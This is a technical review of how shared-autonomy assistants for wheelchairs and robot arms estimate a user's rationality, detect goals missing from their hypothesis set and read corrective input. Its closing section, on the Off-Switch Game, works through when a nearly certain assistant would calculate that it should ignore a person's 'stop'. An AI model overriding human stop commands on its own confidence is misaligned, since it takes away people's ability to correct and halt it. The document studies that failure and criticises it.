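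Confidence in the network dropped sharply when the turn began and recovered as the network's predictions improved. The minimum allowed value of β hardly affected the drop, but recovery took longer when the minimum was higher. This is probably because a higher minimum predicts ordinary driving almost as well as full confidence does, so ordinary driving gives the filter less evidence for returning to full confidence. Nakamura and Bansal chose their two scenarios because the network was likely to fail in them, and tuned the minimum by hand to work in both. The results therefore show that the alarm can work, but not how often it would go off in normal traffic.

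### Estimating β from a whole path

A robot arm with seven joints has no short list of actions whose values the assistant can average. Zurek and colleagues therefore estimate β from how much worse the person's path is than the best path. They extended an idea that earlier researchers had applied to physical corrections of a robot. In their model, a path is more probable the lower its cost for the goal:

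P(path | goal, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path)

The cost might be the arm's distance from the goal, added up over the path. For a path that is still under way, the relevant quantity is its suboptimality S:

S = cost so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best path from the start

For example, suppose the best path from the start costs 60. The person has already incurred a cost of 40, and the best way to finish from here costs 26. Then S is 40 + 26 − 60 = 6. S is zero for someone who has followed the best path exactly.

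The probability of the path so far also depends on a sum over every path the person could have taken, which is too hard to compute exactly. Zurek and colleagues approximate it by treating the cost as quadratic near the best path, a technique known as Laplace's method. Each number the person controls then behaves like a draw from a bell curve whose variance shrinks as β grows. If the person has acted for t time steps and each action has k dimensions, there are tk such numbers, and the probability of the path varies with β as:

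β^(tk/2) × exp(−β × S)

The logarithm is (tk/2) ln β − βS, and its slope is tk/(2β) − S. Setting the slope to zero gives the estimate:

β̂ = tk / (2S)

As in the wheelchair example, the estimate is the β at which the model predicts choices exactly as good as the ones the person made. Dividing by S alone would make the estimate too low for people on long tasks, because small errors add up, so the formula compares S with the number of chances the person had to make errors.

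The assistant calculates β̂ for every listed goal, picks the most probable goal and gives the person a share of min(1, 1/β̂) of the command. If β̂ is below a threshold for every goal, it concludes that the goal is missing from the list. After 20 time steps with three-dimensional actions, tk is 60 and the rule works out as follows:

| Suboptimality S | β̂ | Person's share | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
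| 60 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The formula is unstable at the start. If the first movement happens to be nearly perfect, with S = 0.1 after one step, β̂ is 15 and the assistant takes 93% of the command. Zurek and colleagues used a version that adds a constant λ to S, which corresponds to a prior that favours low β. With λ = 6, β̂ after that first step would be 0.25 and the person would keep full control. However, the constant also makes the assistant slower to help later. The person in the last row of the table would have a β̂ of 2.5 instead of 5.

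A designer would have to allow for two other properties of the formula. First, β̂ depends on the units of cost. Multiplying every cost by ten multiplies S by ten and divides β̂ by ten, so the person in the last row would go from 20% of the command to all of it. The sharing rule's threshold of 1 is therefore meaningful only for a particular scaling of cost, and the costs for different goals need comparable scales.

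Second, the formula gives old and new actions equal weight. Suppose the person moves well towards a known goal for 100 steps, with S = 30 and β̂ = 5, and then sets off for an unknown one. Each new step adds 3 to S, the rate in the first row of the table. The new steps alone would give β̂ = 0.5 and the person full control. But after ten of them, the estimate for the whole path is still 2.75, which leaves the assistant with 64% of the command. The estimate falls to 1 only after 80 new steps. The forgetting step of Fisac and colleagues addresses this problem, and computing S over a recent stretch of the path would also help.

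### The study with eleven operators

Zurek and colleagues tested the rule with 11 people, most with a technical background, who moved a simulated arm by pressing keys. The pandemic ruled out a study with a real arm. Each person used the arm without assistance, with the confidence rule, and with "policy blending" (the distance rule with β fixed at 1), in an order that varied between participants.

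The three tasks were moving to a goal on the assistant's list, moving to a goal not on the list, and pouring from a cup, which was also not on the list. Before each task the participants saw an example path. The researchers measured error as the squared difference from that path and effort as the number of key presses.

On the known goal, the confidence rule reduced effort (p < 0.0001) and error (p = 0.0013) compared with no assistance. It was no worse than policy blending, within margins of 0.065 for effort and 0.26 for error. Estimating β therefore did not noticeably weaken the help when the list included the person's goal.

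On the two unknown tasks, before the assistant had learned anything about them, the confidence rule led to less effort (p = 0.0005) and less error (p = 0.005) than policy blending. Its results were close to those with no assistance, as they should be, because a low β̂ gives the person the whole command. The margins for effort were small, at 0.035 for the unknown goal and 0.03 for pouring. The margins for error were 1.4 and 4.5, so the findings on accuracy are less precise.

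The researchers also added up the arm's squared speed as a sign of how smoothly it moved. Policy blending scored best by this measure on the pouring task, even though it had steered people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. An assistant that monitored only smoothness would have wrongly concluded that it was helping.

At this stage, participants rated all three methods poorly on the unknown tasks, including on whether the robot understood them and whether its assistance was useful. The confidence rule had removed the harm done by wrong help but provided no other help. An empowerment fallback could fill that gap, but Zurek and colleagues did not try one. Their assistant later learned the new goals from demonstrations.

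### Unsteady hands and missing goals

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator who wants a known goal might look like someone with a new one. In the five-action example, a person with a tremor might want A but press left only 30% of the time and spread the rest of their presses over the other actions. The estimate for A is then 0.30, lower than the 0.77 for the person who was going up and left to a goal that isn't on the list. Under the sharing rule, the person with the tremor would get no help, even though the assistant has the right goal and they need help the most.

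No threshold on β can flag the person heading for C without also flagging the person with the tremor. The assistant could instead compare β̂ with each user's own normal value. It could also look at the direction of the errors, since the person with the tremor errs in every direction, while someone heading for C errs in the same direction every time. β̂ doesn't capture this difference because it uses only each press's value for the goal.

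*More Than Irrational* (2025) replaces the single noise parameter with a specific cause of mistakes, limited memory. As the user acts, its method revises a set of weighted guesses about how much they can remember and what they currently believe. In simulations, it recovered the true memory limits from observation alone. If memory is the reason for a person's odd behaviour, this could stop an assistant from mistaking forgetfulness for a new goal, for example when someone in the wheelchair turns back because they forgot which door was locked.

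### What work in 2026 adds

Online estimation of β has not become standard. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* uses a fixed β of 10, fitted in advance. A fixed value can suit the average user, but it does not indicate when the current user wants something else.

*GUIDER* (2026) identifies a practical obstacle in most shared-autonomy systems, which tie intent inference tightly to the control policy. Its method instead produces a separate probability distribution over possible grasps that different controllers can use. An assistant that starts an empowerment fallback when β is low would need a similar separate output for β. The system of Zurek and colleagues already uses β̂ both to mix the two commands and to detect that a goal is missing.

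The clearest advance is in speed. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) keep a joint belief over goals and β and use it to simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. With ten goals and five values of β, predicting one person's movements ten steps ahead takes 0.008 seconds. They report a 300-fold speed-up over plain code on an ordinary processor, which took 2.5 seconds. Compiled code on the same processor took 0.23 seconds, so the graphics processor itself accounts for a factor of about 29.

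They also drove a real robot around up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. The system considered 21 possible goals and updated its predictions 11 times per second. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier demonstrations of this approach used at most two people and slow robots. Whenever a person left a goal, the system reset its beliefs about their next goal and their β to uniform, which is a more abrupt way of forgetting than gradual smoothing.

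Some near-misses still occurred, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They also saw people change course because of the robot, the same effect that caused the simpler model's errors in the roundabout. In their experiments, people were asked to walk to specified places, and a missing goal was not tested. The speed-up applies to predicting movements, whereas updating a belief over fifty pairs of goals and β values already took little computation. For an arm like the one in the eleven-person study, much of the computation goes into finding the best path to every listed goal, and the assistant in that study updated its estimates only twice a second.

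Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, estimate a different kind of rationality, using *level-k* models in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their partner. The simplest person ignores the robot, the next responds to a robot that expects the simplest person, and so on. The researchers compute five such human policies in advance. During the task, the robot predicts how the machine would move under each policy, adds up each prediction's differences from the actual movement, and turns the five totals into probabilities.

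They tested this with simulated people whose behaviour mixed the five policies in known proportions. On a standard control problem, the divergence between the true and estimated proportions fell from 0.471 to 0.002 in eight seconds in the best case. On a simulated two-joint arm, the divergence was still 0.476 after a minute in the worst case. On the control problem, the robot's accumulated cost was 40.1% and 27.5% lower than with two simpler ways of using the same estimates. Part of this reduction came from shifting work to the simulated person, whose effort rose slightly while the robot's fell by more than three quarters.

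This work uses a richer model of the person but assumes that their goal is known and fixed. It also has the same weakness as the goal posterior, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the five totals. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues state that their method can't identify behaviour outside the five policies. All five totals would grow quickly if the person were doing something else, which would be a warning, but the robot uses only the probabilities.

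## Testing whether any goal in the assistant's set explains the person

A low β for goal A may only mean that the person wants B. If no goal in the set explains the person's behavior, the set itself may be wrong, but most methods never check for this. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the definition of goal recognition assumes the true goal is among the candidates. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), most work in its field updates probabilities over a fixed set of goals. In the experiments in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), existing systems performed poorly and frustrated their users when the set of possible intents was wrong or unknown.

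### A joint belief over objectives and β

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied situational confidence to a robot arm that learns how a person wants a task done. The hypothesis set here contains cost functions instead of destinations. The arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table, and its model of the person has three features: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. A vector θ of three weights sets how much each feature counts:

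cost of a path = θ₁ × speed + θ₂ × distance from table + θ₃ × closeness to laptop

The probability of a path is proportional to exp(−β × cost), as in the model that Zurek and colleagues later used. Because β multiplies every weight, doubling all the weights and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so no demonstration could distinguish the two, and a low β would mean nothing by itself. Bobu and colleagues therefore scale every weight vector so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. Before scaling, each feature has a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. After scaling, (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0) become the same objective, and 19 distinct objectives remain.

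The robot combines these with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 and updates its belief in all 171 pairs by Bayes' rule. It then applies this test to the whole set:

raise a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β given that θ is below a threshold

A high β for even one objective prevents the flag, since that objective could be the person's. When β is low for all of them, the belief over θ stays close to the prior. Bobu and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated path that kept the cup away from the person's body, although distance from the body was not one of the three features. The belief spread almost evenly over the 19 objectives and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

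The exact calculation sums over every possible path. Bobu and colleagues instead summed over 1,500 paths, each optimised for randomly chosen weights. They concede they can't justify this sampling theoretically, although it worked in practice.

### Four sets of demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. The arm held a cup of coffee, and each person moved it from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across the laptop, to just above the table. The robot's model had the same three features throughout.

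| Instruction | Covered by the model? | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β for the laptop objective in 10 of 12 cases | Same objective, with β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every objective | Low β for every objective, more firmly |
| Same instruction, different starting position | No | High β for the laptop objective on some paths, low β for everything on others | Fairly low β, with the laptop objective ahead |
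| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several objectives favoured, no clear peak | Correct objective, with a fairly high β |

The third row shows the most serious failure. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot became confident that these people were avoiding the laptop. The flag could not be raised because that objective was in the set and explained their paths well.

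Bobu and colleagues note that the robot may still do the task well using the wrong feature. But this depends on where the laptop and the person are. If someone moved the laptop to the other end of the table, a robot that accounted only for the laptop might carry the coffee right past the person. The participants who exposed the mistake took the shortest route around their own bodies and ignored the laptop. An assistant that watches one person do a task once may never see such a path.

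The fourth row shows a possible false alarm. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the best path drops the cup at once and then moves it along just above the tabletop. Most people lowered it gradually, which felt more natural to them but was suboptimal under this feature. The full set of demonstrations resolved the ambiguity and raised β. In the first row, adding demonstrations lowered β from about 100 for the best single demonstration to about 1 for the joint estimate, because two people came too close to the laptop.

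Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis set from a wrong Boltzmann model. The person with a tremor who wants A would therefore still set off the alarm.

### Judging a single push

A person can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. One push contains much less information than a whole demonstration, and the robot has to respond almost immediately, so it can't update a large table of objectives. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the effort of the push with the least effort that would have had the same effect.

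The robot first bends its planned path in the direction of the push and calculates the features of the bent path. It then finds the smallest push that would have produced those same features. The estimate is:

β̂ = k / [2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push)]

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how strongly people are assumed to mind effort. The formula has the same form as tk/(2S) in the eleven-operator study, with wasted effort in place of the path's suboptimality. The weights θ drop out because both pushes lead to the same features. The robot can therefore estimate β before it works out what the person wants, if it assumes that people first decide which features they want and then choose a push.

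For example, suppose the only feature in the set is height above the table, pushes have two dimensions and λ is 1. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways has an effort of 9.25. A push of 3 units straight down would have changed the height just as much with an effort of 9, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. If the person instead pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, the effort is 25 and β̂ is only 0.06. Most of the second push did not change the height, so the person probably cares about something other than height.

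To decide which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues added a yes-or-no variable E for whether the robot's features explain the push. They collected pushes whose purpose they knew, labelled each one, and fitted separate distributions of β̂ to the explained and unexplained pushes. For a new push, the robot starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule. If a β̂ of 0.06 were nine times as common among unexplained pushes, the probability that the push is explained would be 10%, and the robot would learn little from it. Using labelled data also avoids the problem of units, because changing λ would rescale the estimates for old and new pushes alike.

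The labelled pushes came from 12 other people, who each tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or its angle. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers added and removed features in its model, so that the same push could count as explained under one model and unexplained under another. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), though it varied widely with how well people pushed. For unexplained pushes, it was close to zero. The unexplained pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned false preferences from them.

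Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it learned. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and the researchers ran two tasks for each problem, one with the relevant feature in the set and one without it. They compared the new method with one that keeps β fixed and learns from every push. Regret is the difference between the features of the desired path and those of the path the arm took.

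| Measure | Relevant feature in the set | Relevant feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the weights while learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This is expected because a robot that detects a missing feature still lacks that feature. One weakness of the study is that the pushes used to fit the distributions of β̂ already included corrections of height and angle, so it is unclear how well the fitted distributions would work for other kinds of correction.

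*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature. If a feature varies widely across someone's demonstrations of a task, they may not care about it or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which a person does or doesn't attend to the feature, then asks about the features that seem neglected. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature before asking for more demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while asking without naming it worsened the reward by 0.018.

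The researchers always named the right feature, so the study measured how much a good question helps, not how accurate the detection is. The method also assumes that the list of relevant features is complete, so it can find a listed feature that the demonstrations left unclear but not one missing from the list.

### Counting the orders a robot would have followed

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders but may disobey them. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received and takes the action that is best under that estimate. It can do better than a robot that always obeys when people make mistakes, but it can do worse if its model lacks some of the features.

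To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues use the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable, without any prior. After a single order, if any weights make the ordered action the best one, multiplying those weights by a large number brings the Boltzmann probability of the order close to 1. (The weights need an upper limit, or the estimate would grow forever.) The ordered action is therefore also the best one under the estimate, and the robot obeys. The robot disobeys a first order only if the order is *dominated*, meaning that no weights make it the best action.

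In the hall, a sensible order can look dominated because the assistant lacks the feature behind it. Suppose the assistant's only feature is leftward movement, which is 1 for a left press, −1 for a right press and 0 for up and down. A positive weight makes a left press the best and a negative weight makes a right press the best, but no weight makes an upward press the best. If the assistant has a second feature for movement up the plan, an upward press is best for anyone who cares only about that feature.

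The robot in the paper obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order under that estimate. If the model is right and dominated orders are rare, it should find that it would have followed nearly all of them. If the share it would have followed is too low, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it starts to act on an estimate based on all the orders so far.

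In simulations with ten actions, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The simulated people all followed the Boltzmann model. A wrong assumption about β can't disrupt the method, because it only rescales the estimated weights.

However, the check can't always find a missing feature. If ten actions have random values on nine features, every action is best for some weights, because ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they form. A robot whose model includes nine of the ten relevant features would therefore pass the check. With only one feature in the model, just two of the ten actions can be best, so the problem is obvious. Ten orders are also a small sample. The chance that none of them is dominated is about 0.1% if half of all orders are dominated, but 60% if 5% are.

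A short list of destinations creates the opposite problem, because dominated presses are common even when the list is right. In the five-action example, left is best for A, right is best for B, and no other action is best for either. The person heading for C would score 0 out of 10, but someone who wants A would average only 7, because 30% of their presses are up, down or staying put. The threshold would have to be well below 7 to avoid frequent false alarms. The person with a tremor would average just under 5, and the person going up and left to an unlisted goal would average 5, so the check can't distinguish these two people either.

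The method does not work for a fully Bayesian assistant, because the assistant's prior can outweigh a single order. Suppose the assistant gives A a prior probability of 99% and the person presses right. This press is eight times as probable under B, so the odds on A fall from 99:1 to about 12:1. The assistant still goes left, although B is on its list and explains the press well. A low rate of obedience could therefore result from either the prior or a missing goal.

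Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever any robot of this general kind would. They also show that a robot that uses its posterior mean may reject an order that isn't dominated. They know of no equally simple sign that this Bayesian robot is missing features. However, it could calculate the maximum-likelihood estimate separately, just for this check.

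### Adding "none of these" to the list

A Bayesian assistant can include the possibility of a missing goal in its belief. The simplest version adds a hypothesis called "none of these", under which the person presses at random. This is the same as allowing β = 0 for every goal. If the new hypothesis starts at 1% in the five-action example and the other two share the rest, upward presses change the posterior as follows:

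| Upward presses | A | B | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 64.9% | 32.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 1.9% | 38.5% |
| 6 | 43.3% | 0.7% | 56.0% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

The assistant favors A at first but not later. If it waited for 80% certainty before acting, it would never act on A. If the person does want A and presses left three times, the probability of "none of these" falls below 0.1%.

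The size of the prior matters little here because the odds on "none of these" against A double with every upward press. Making the prior ten times smaller delays the change by only three or four presses. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) explain in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* that one can safely leave out an unlikely or unknown theory when either no unknown theory explains the data or a known one already makes them reasonably probable. In the hall, neither condition holds, because C explains the presses and both listed goals make them very improbable.

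Adding this hypothesis does not by itself fix the entropy-weighted bonus. After ten presses, the assistant is confident again, this time in "none of these", so the entropy of the three probabilities is only 17% of its maximum. The weight on empowerment is therefore low even though the assistant has recognised that it doesn't know the goal. To fix this, the weight would have to depend directly on the probability of "none of these".

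It is harder to decide what behaviour to expect under this hypothesis. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) warns that when "none of the above" is added to a model, its likelihood is hard to calculate and can change the posterior substantially. Random pressing is a poor description of someone heading for C, and it wins in the table only because A and B fit even worse.

If a listed goal predicts the person's presses slightly better than chance, the assistant favours it over "none of these". The person who presses left half the time and up half the time moves the odds towards A by an average of 0.29 bits per press, so the assistant becomes certain of A even though their goal isn't listed. The person with a tremor wants A, but their presses move the odds towards "none of these", which overtakes A after about 25 presses.

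The "none of these" hypothesis can also gain probability too slowly. In the original version of the hall, with β fixed at 1, an upward press is only slightly less probable under A than under random pressing. After 40 upward presses, A still has a probability of 88%, and "none of these" overtakes it only after about 81 presses.

A designer could describe an unknown goal more specifically. For example, the assistant might expect someone with an unlisted goal to favour one of the five actions 80% of the time, without knowing in advance which one. Four upward presses would then raise "none of these" from 1% to 94%. But this version also fits someone who steers steadily to A, so after twenty left presses in a row, "none of these" would be more probable than A. Excluding left and right from the favoured actions would remove that error, but the assistant would then miss an unlisted goal that lies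 beyond A or B.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule instead of a probability. A language model proposes goals for a robot arm, and the assistant compares the direction of the person's input with the direction of the help it would give towards each goal. If the input points more than 90 degrees away from all of these directions, the assistant doesn't help and the person keeps control. The system also limits the probability of any one goal to 95%.

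This rule needs no model of random behaviour, but it applies to few directions when the goals are spread out. If A is directly to the left and B directly to the right, no direction is more than 90 degrees from both, so the rule would never apply to the person heading for C. A mistake would do limited harm in this system because the assistant's share of the command is only 10%. Eleven of 12 participants preferred this system to the three alternatives, but the study did not test the rule separately from the rest of the system.

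### Checking what the model predicts

One can also reject a model without describing an alternative. A *posterior predictive check* simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. The comparison uses a *test statistic*, a number chosen to capture some aspect of the data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* defines the result as the probability, under the fitted model, that the simulated statistic is larger than the real one. A very small value means the model would rarely produce data like these.

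After ten upward presses, the assistant is nearly certain that the goal is A, so it would simulate people who want A. These simulated people press up once in ten presses on average, and only 1.3% of them press up four or more times. Even four upward presses out of ten would therefore be a warning, and ten would be practically impossible under the model.

The choice of statistic can solve a problem that β̂ could not. For someone who wants A, all four actions other than left are equally bad, so the Boltzmann model expects the wrong presses to be spread evenly over them whatever β is. A suitable statistic is therefore how many of the wrong presses are the same:

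| Person | Ten typical presses | Probability that all the wrong presses match |
|---|---|---|
| Heading straight up to C | 10 up | 1 in 262,144 |
| Heading up and left to an unlisted goal | 5 left, 5 up | 1 in 256 |
| Wants A but has a tremor | 3 left, the rest spread out | They don't match, so no warning |

This check flags the two people with unlisted goals but not the person with the tremor. It would also flag someone who detours around a wet patch or habitually swings wide, so it can't establish that a goal is missing. But the model is wrong in those cases too, whereas an unsteady hand is only ordinary noise.

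A badly chosen statistic can hide the problem. Suppose the assistant estimates β from the second person's presses and then checks the number of left presses. The estimate is 0.77, and with that value the model predicts that exactly half the presses will be left. The check can't fail, because the assistant has already adjusted β to match that number. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) explains that posterior predictive checks are too easy to pass in general, because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it.

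Li and Huggins instead fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. They prove that, with enough data, this check is almost certain to detect the error if the model can't match the average of the chosen statistic. If the model can match it, the check may miss the error however much data there is. In their example, the statistic is the mean and the model assumes the wrong amount of noise. The check can detect when the assumed noise is too small, but almost never when it is too large. By analogy, an assistant whose β is too low expects so much noise that it may not notice that the person's goal is missing from its set.

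They also propose a second version, the divided check, whose chance of detecting an error does approach certainty. It works better with large datasets and subtle errors, while the simple split works better with little data or large errors. An assistant usually has little data, but it can get fresh test data without setting any aside by predicting each press before the person makes it and then comparing the prediction with the actual press.

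*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) presents a check that also shows which part of a model is wrong. It rewrites every random part of the model using numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is right. For someone who wants A, presses to the left could correspond to numbers from 0 to 0.6, and upward presses to numbers from 0.6 to 0.7. Ten upward presses would then all give numbers in that narrow range, which suggests that the model is wrong about how people press. Applying the same check to the goals inferred over many tasks could show that the prior is wrong instead.

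### Why a longer list can hide the error

One response to missing goals is to list more of them, which helps only if the longer list includes what the person wants. Milli and colleagues recommend adding features, because in their simulations extra features made the robot more obedient and still let it outperform blind obedience, while missing features could make it do worse. If the longer list of goals still lacks the person's, the assistant has more ways to explain their behaviour wrongly.

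Suppose the designers of the hall add goal D, straight up the plan and some way beyond C. Someone who wants D presses up with probability 0.6 and takes each other action with probability 0.1. Ten upward presses are then about 59,000 times as probable under D as under random pressing. The person heading for C appears to be steering very well toward D, so β̂ is high. The probability of "none of these" falls almost to zero, and a check for repeated wrong presses finds nothing, because upward presses are right for D.

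The mistake becomes visible only when the person reaches C and stops. Each time step without movement then halves the odds of D relative to random pressing. If the three goals start at 33% each and "none of these" at 1%, the person has to stay still for 21 steps before "none of these" becomes more likely than D. Detection is delayed because the person's movement toward C also fit D well. If the list had contained only A and B, the assistant would have had doubts long before the person arrived.

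Some hypothesis may always fit when a model is more expressive, which Bobu (2020) calls a fundamental problem in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*. Bobu proposes gathering more evidence, and more varied evidence, because a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain many different actions than one. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) notes that this is difficult with a single correction, because one push provides very little data compared with the number of features that could be missing. Bobu also suggests starting with a small hypothesis set and switching to a larger one when β is low for every hypothesis in the small set, which would keep the early warning that the small set provides.

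Some newer methods don't use a fixed list of possible goals. The algorithm in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes new goals after every action, weights them by how well they explain what the person has done, and keeps a limited number. This makes the true goal more likely to appear at some point, but a poor proposal can still rank highest if the others are worse. A method that keeps generating goals to fit the latest actions also tends to find one that fits, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the goal is right.

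## Reading corrections, takeovers and silence

The tests so far treat a person's actions as attempts to reach a goal, but many actions are reactions to the help. Someone whose wheelchair drifts left may push the joystick right, switch the assistance off or shout "stop". *Corrective input* is anything a person does to oppose, undo, redirect or stop the help. It can expose mistakes that the earlier tests miss. For example, if the person wants C but the assistant infers D, which lies straight beyond C, the person will probably pull back as soon as the assistant pushes them past C.

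### Kinds of corrective input

| Signal | What an assistant can measure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing command | Angle between the person's command and the assistant's | The person dislikes the speed or route, not the goal |
| Push on a robot arm | Effort that the known features don't explain | A clumsy push |
| Undo | Share of the assistant's actions that the person reverses, and how soon | The action came too early |
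| Takeover | How long the person turns the assistance down or off | The person likes to steer |
| Spoken correction | Whether it contradicts the assistant's goal or beliefs | The speaker misremembers |
| Stop | Whether the person gave the command | An accidental press or an unrelated danger |

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm with a joystick and computed an angle of this kind, between the person's command and the one the machine executed. When the angle was large, people tended to report less control over the arm. The researchers suggest that a system could monitor the angle during a task.

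A drawback of this version for detecting a wrong goal is that the angle depends on the assistant's share α, because the executed command already includes the person's own. If the person presses up and the assistant pushes left equally hard, the angle is 14° at α = 0.2, 45° at α = 0.5 and 76° at α = 0.8. The two original commands differ by 90° in all three cases, so the angle between them seems a better warning sign.

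*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) measures corrective input by how often the robot's predicted goal changes during a trial. This detects people who steer the robot from one listed goal to another. But someone who fights an assistant that stays certain of goal A scores zero, the same as someone content with the help. An alarm therefore has to measure what the person does, whether or not the prediction changes.

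Takeovers are easy to detect but ambiguous. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, 3 of the 18 participants preferred to steer without help in every task, including one in which an assistant knew all the possible goals. People may also put up with a level of help they would not have chosen. Collier and colleagues gave their participants a dial for changing α at any time. In two-thirds of 192 trials, the participant never moved it after the start, and only 15.6% of trials included a change big enough to notice. The researchers suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. The assistant always had the right goal, so the study doesn't show how people would use the dial when the help is wrong.

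### Why the goal posterior dilutes a correction

The simplest way to use a correction is to treat it as one more action and update the goal posterior. In the five-action example, the odds on A after ten upward presses are 1,024 to 1. Suppose the person then makes a correction that is ten times as probable under B as under A. The odds fall to about 102 to 1, which still leaves A at 99%, so the assistant keeps pushing left.

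A second correction leaves A at 91% and a third at 51%. Only the fourth puts B ahead, and B is wrong too. No correction can raise the probability of C, because C isn't on the list. Later corrections also have less effect. After twenty upward presses, the odds on A are about a million to one, and the person would need seven corrections to put B ahead.

This scheme handles "stop" even less well. If the model leaves out the assistant's actions, "stop" is equally likely whether the person wants A or B, so it doesn't change the posterior. If the model includes the assistant's push to the left, "stop" becomes evidence for B, and enough such evidence would make the assistant respond to "stop" by pushing right.

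One remedy is to keep a separate probability that the current help is wrong for any reason. Its prior should come from how often the assistant's help has been wrong in the past, not from the goal posterior. Suppose the help is wrong in 5% of tasks, and that in any given second people say "stop" with probability 20% if the help is wrong and 1% if it is right. One "stop" then raises the probability of wrong help from 5% to 51%, and another raises it to 95%. The calculation doesn't use the odds of 1,024 to 1 on A. The yes-or-no variable that Bobu and colleagues added serves a similar purpose for pushes on a robot arm.

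### When an assistant has reason to ignore "stop"

An assistant that understands "stop" may still not obey it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options, because the action goes ahead only when it does some good. Letting them decide is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

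The result weakens when people make mistakes and the robot is nearly certain. Suppose a push to the left is worth 1 if the person wants A and −1 if they want B. The assistant gives A a probability p above one half and expects the person to decide wrongly with probability e:

value of pushing without asking = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of letting the person decide = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Letting the person decide is better only if e is smaller than 1 − p. The assistant therefore defers only if it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. After three upward presses, 1 − p is 11%, so the assistant would defer to most people. After ten, 1 − p is just under 0.1%, so an assistant that expects the person to make one mistake in a thousand decisions would calculate that it should ignore them.

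Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation gives the wrong answer when the assistant's certainty comes from a misspecified model, as it does in the hall.

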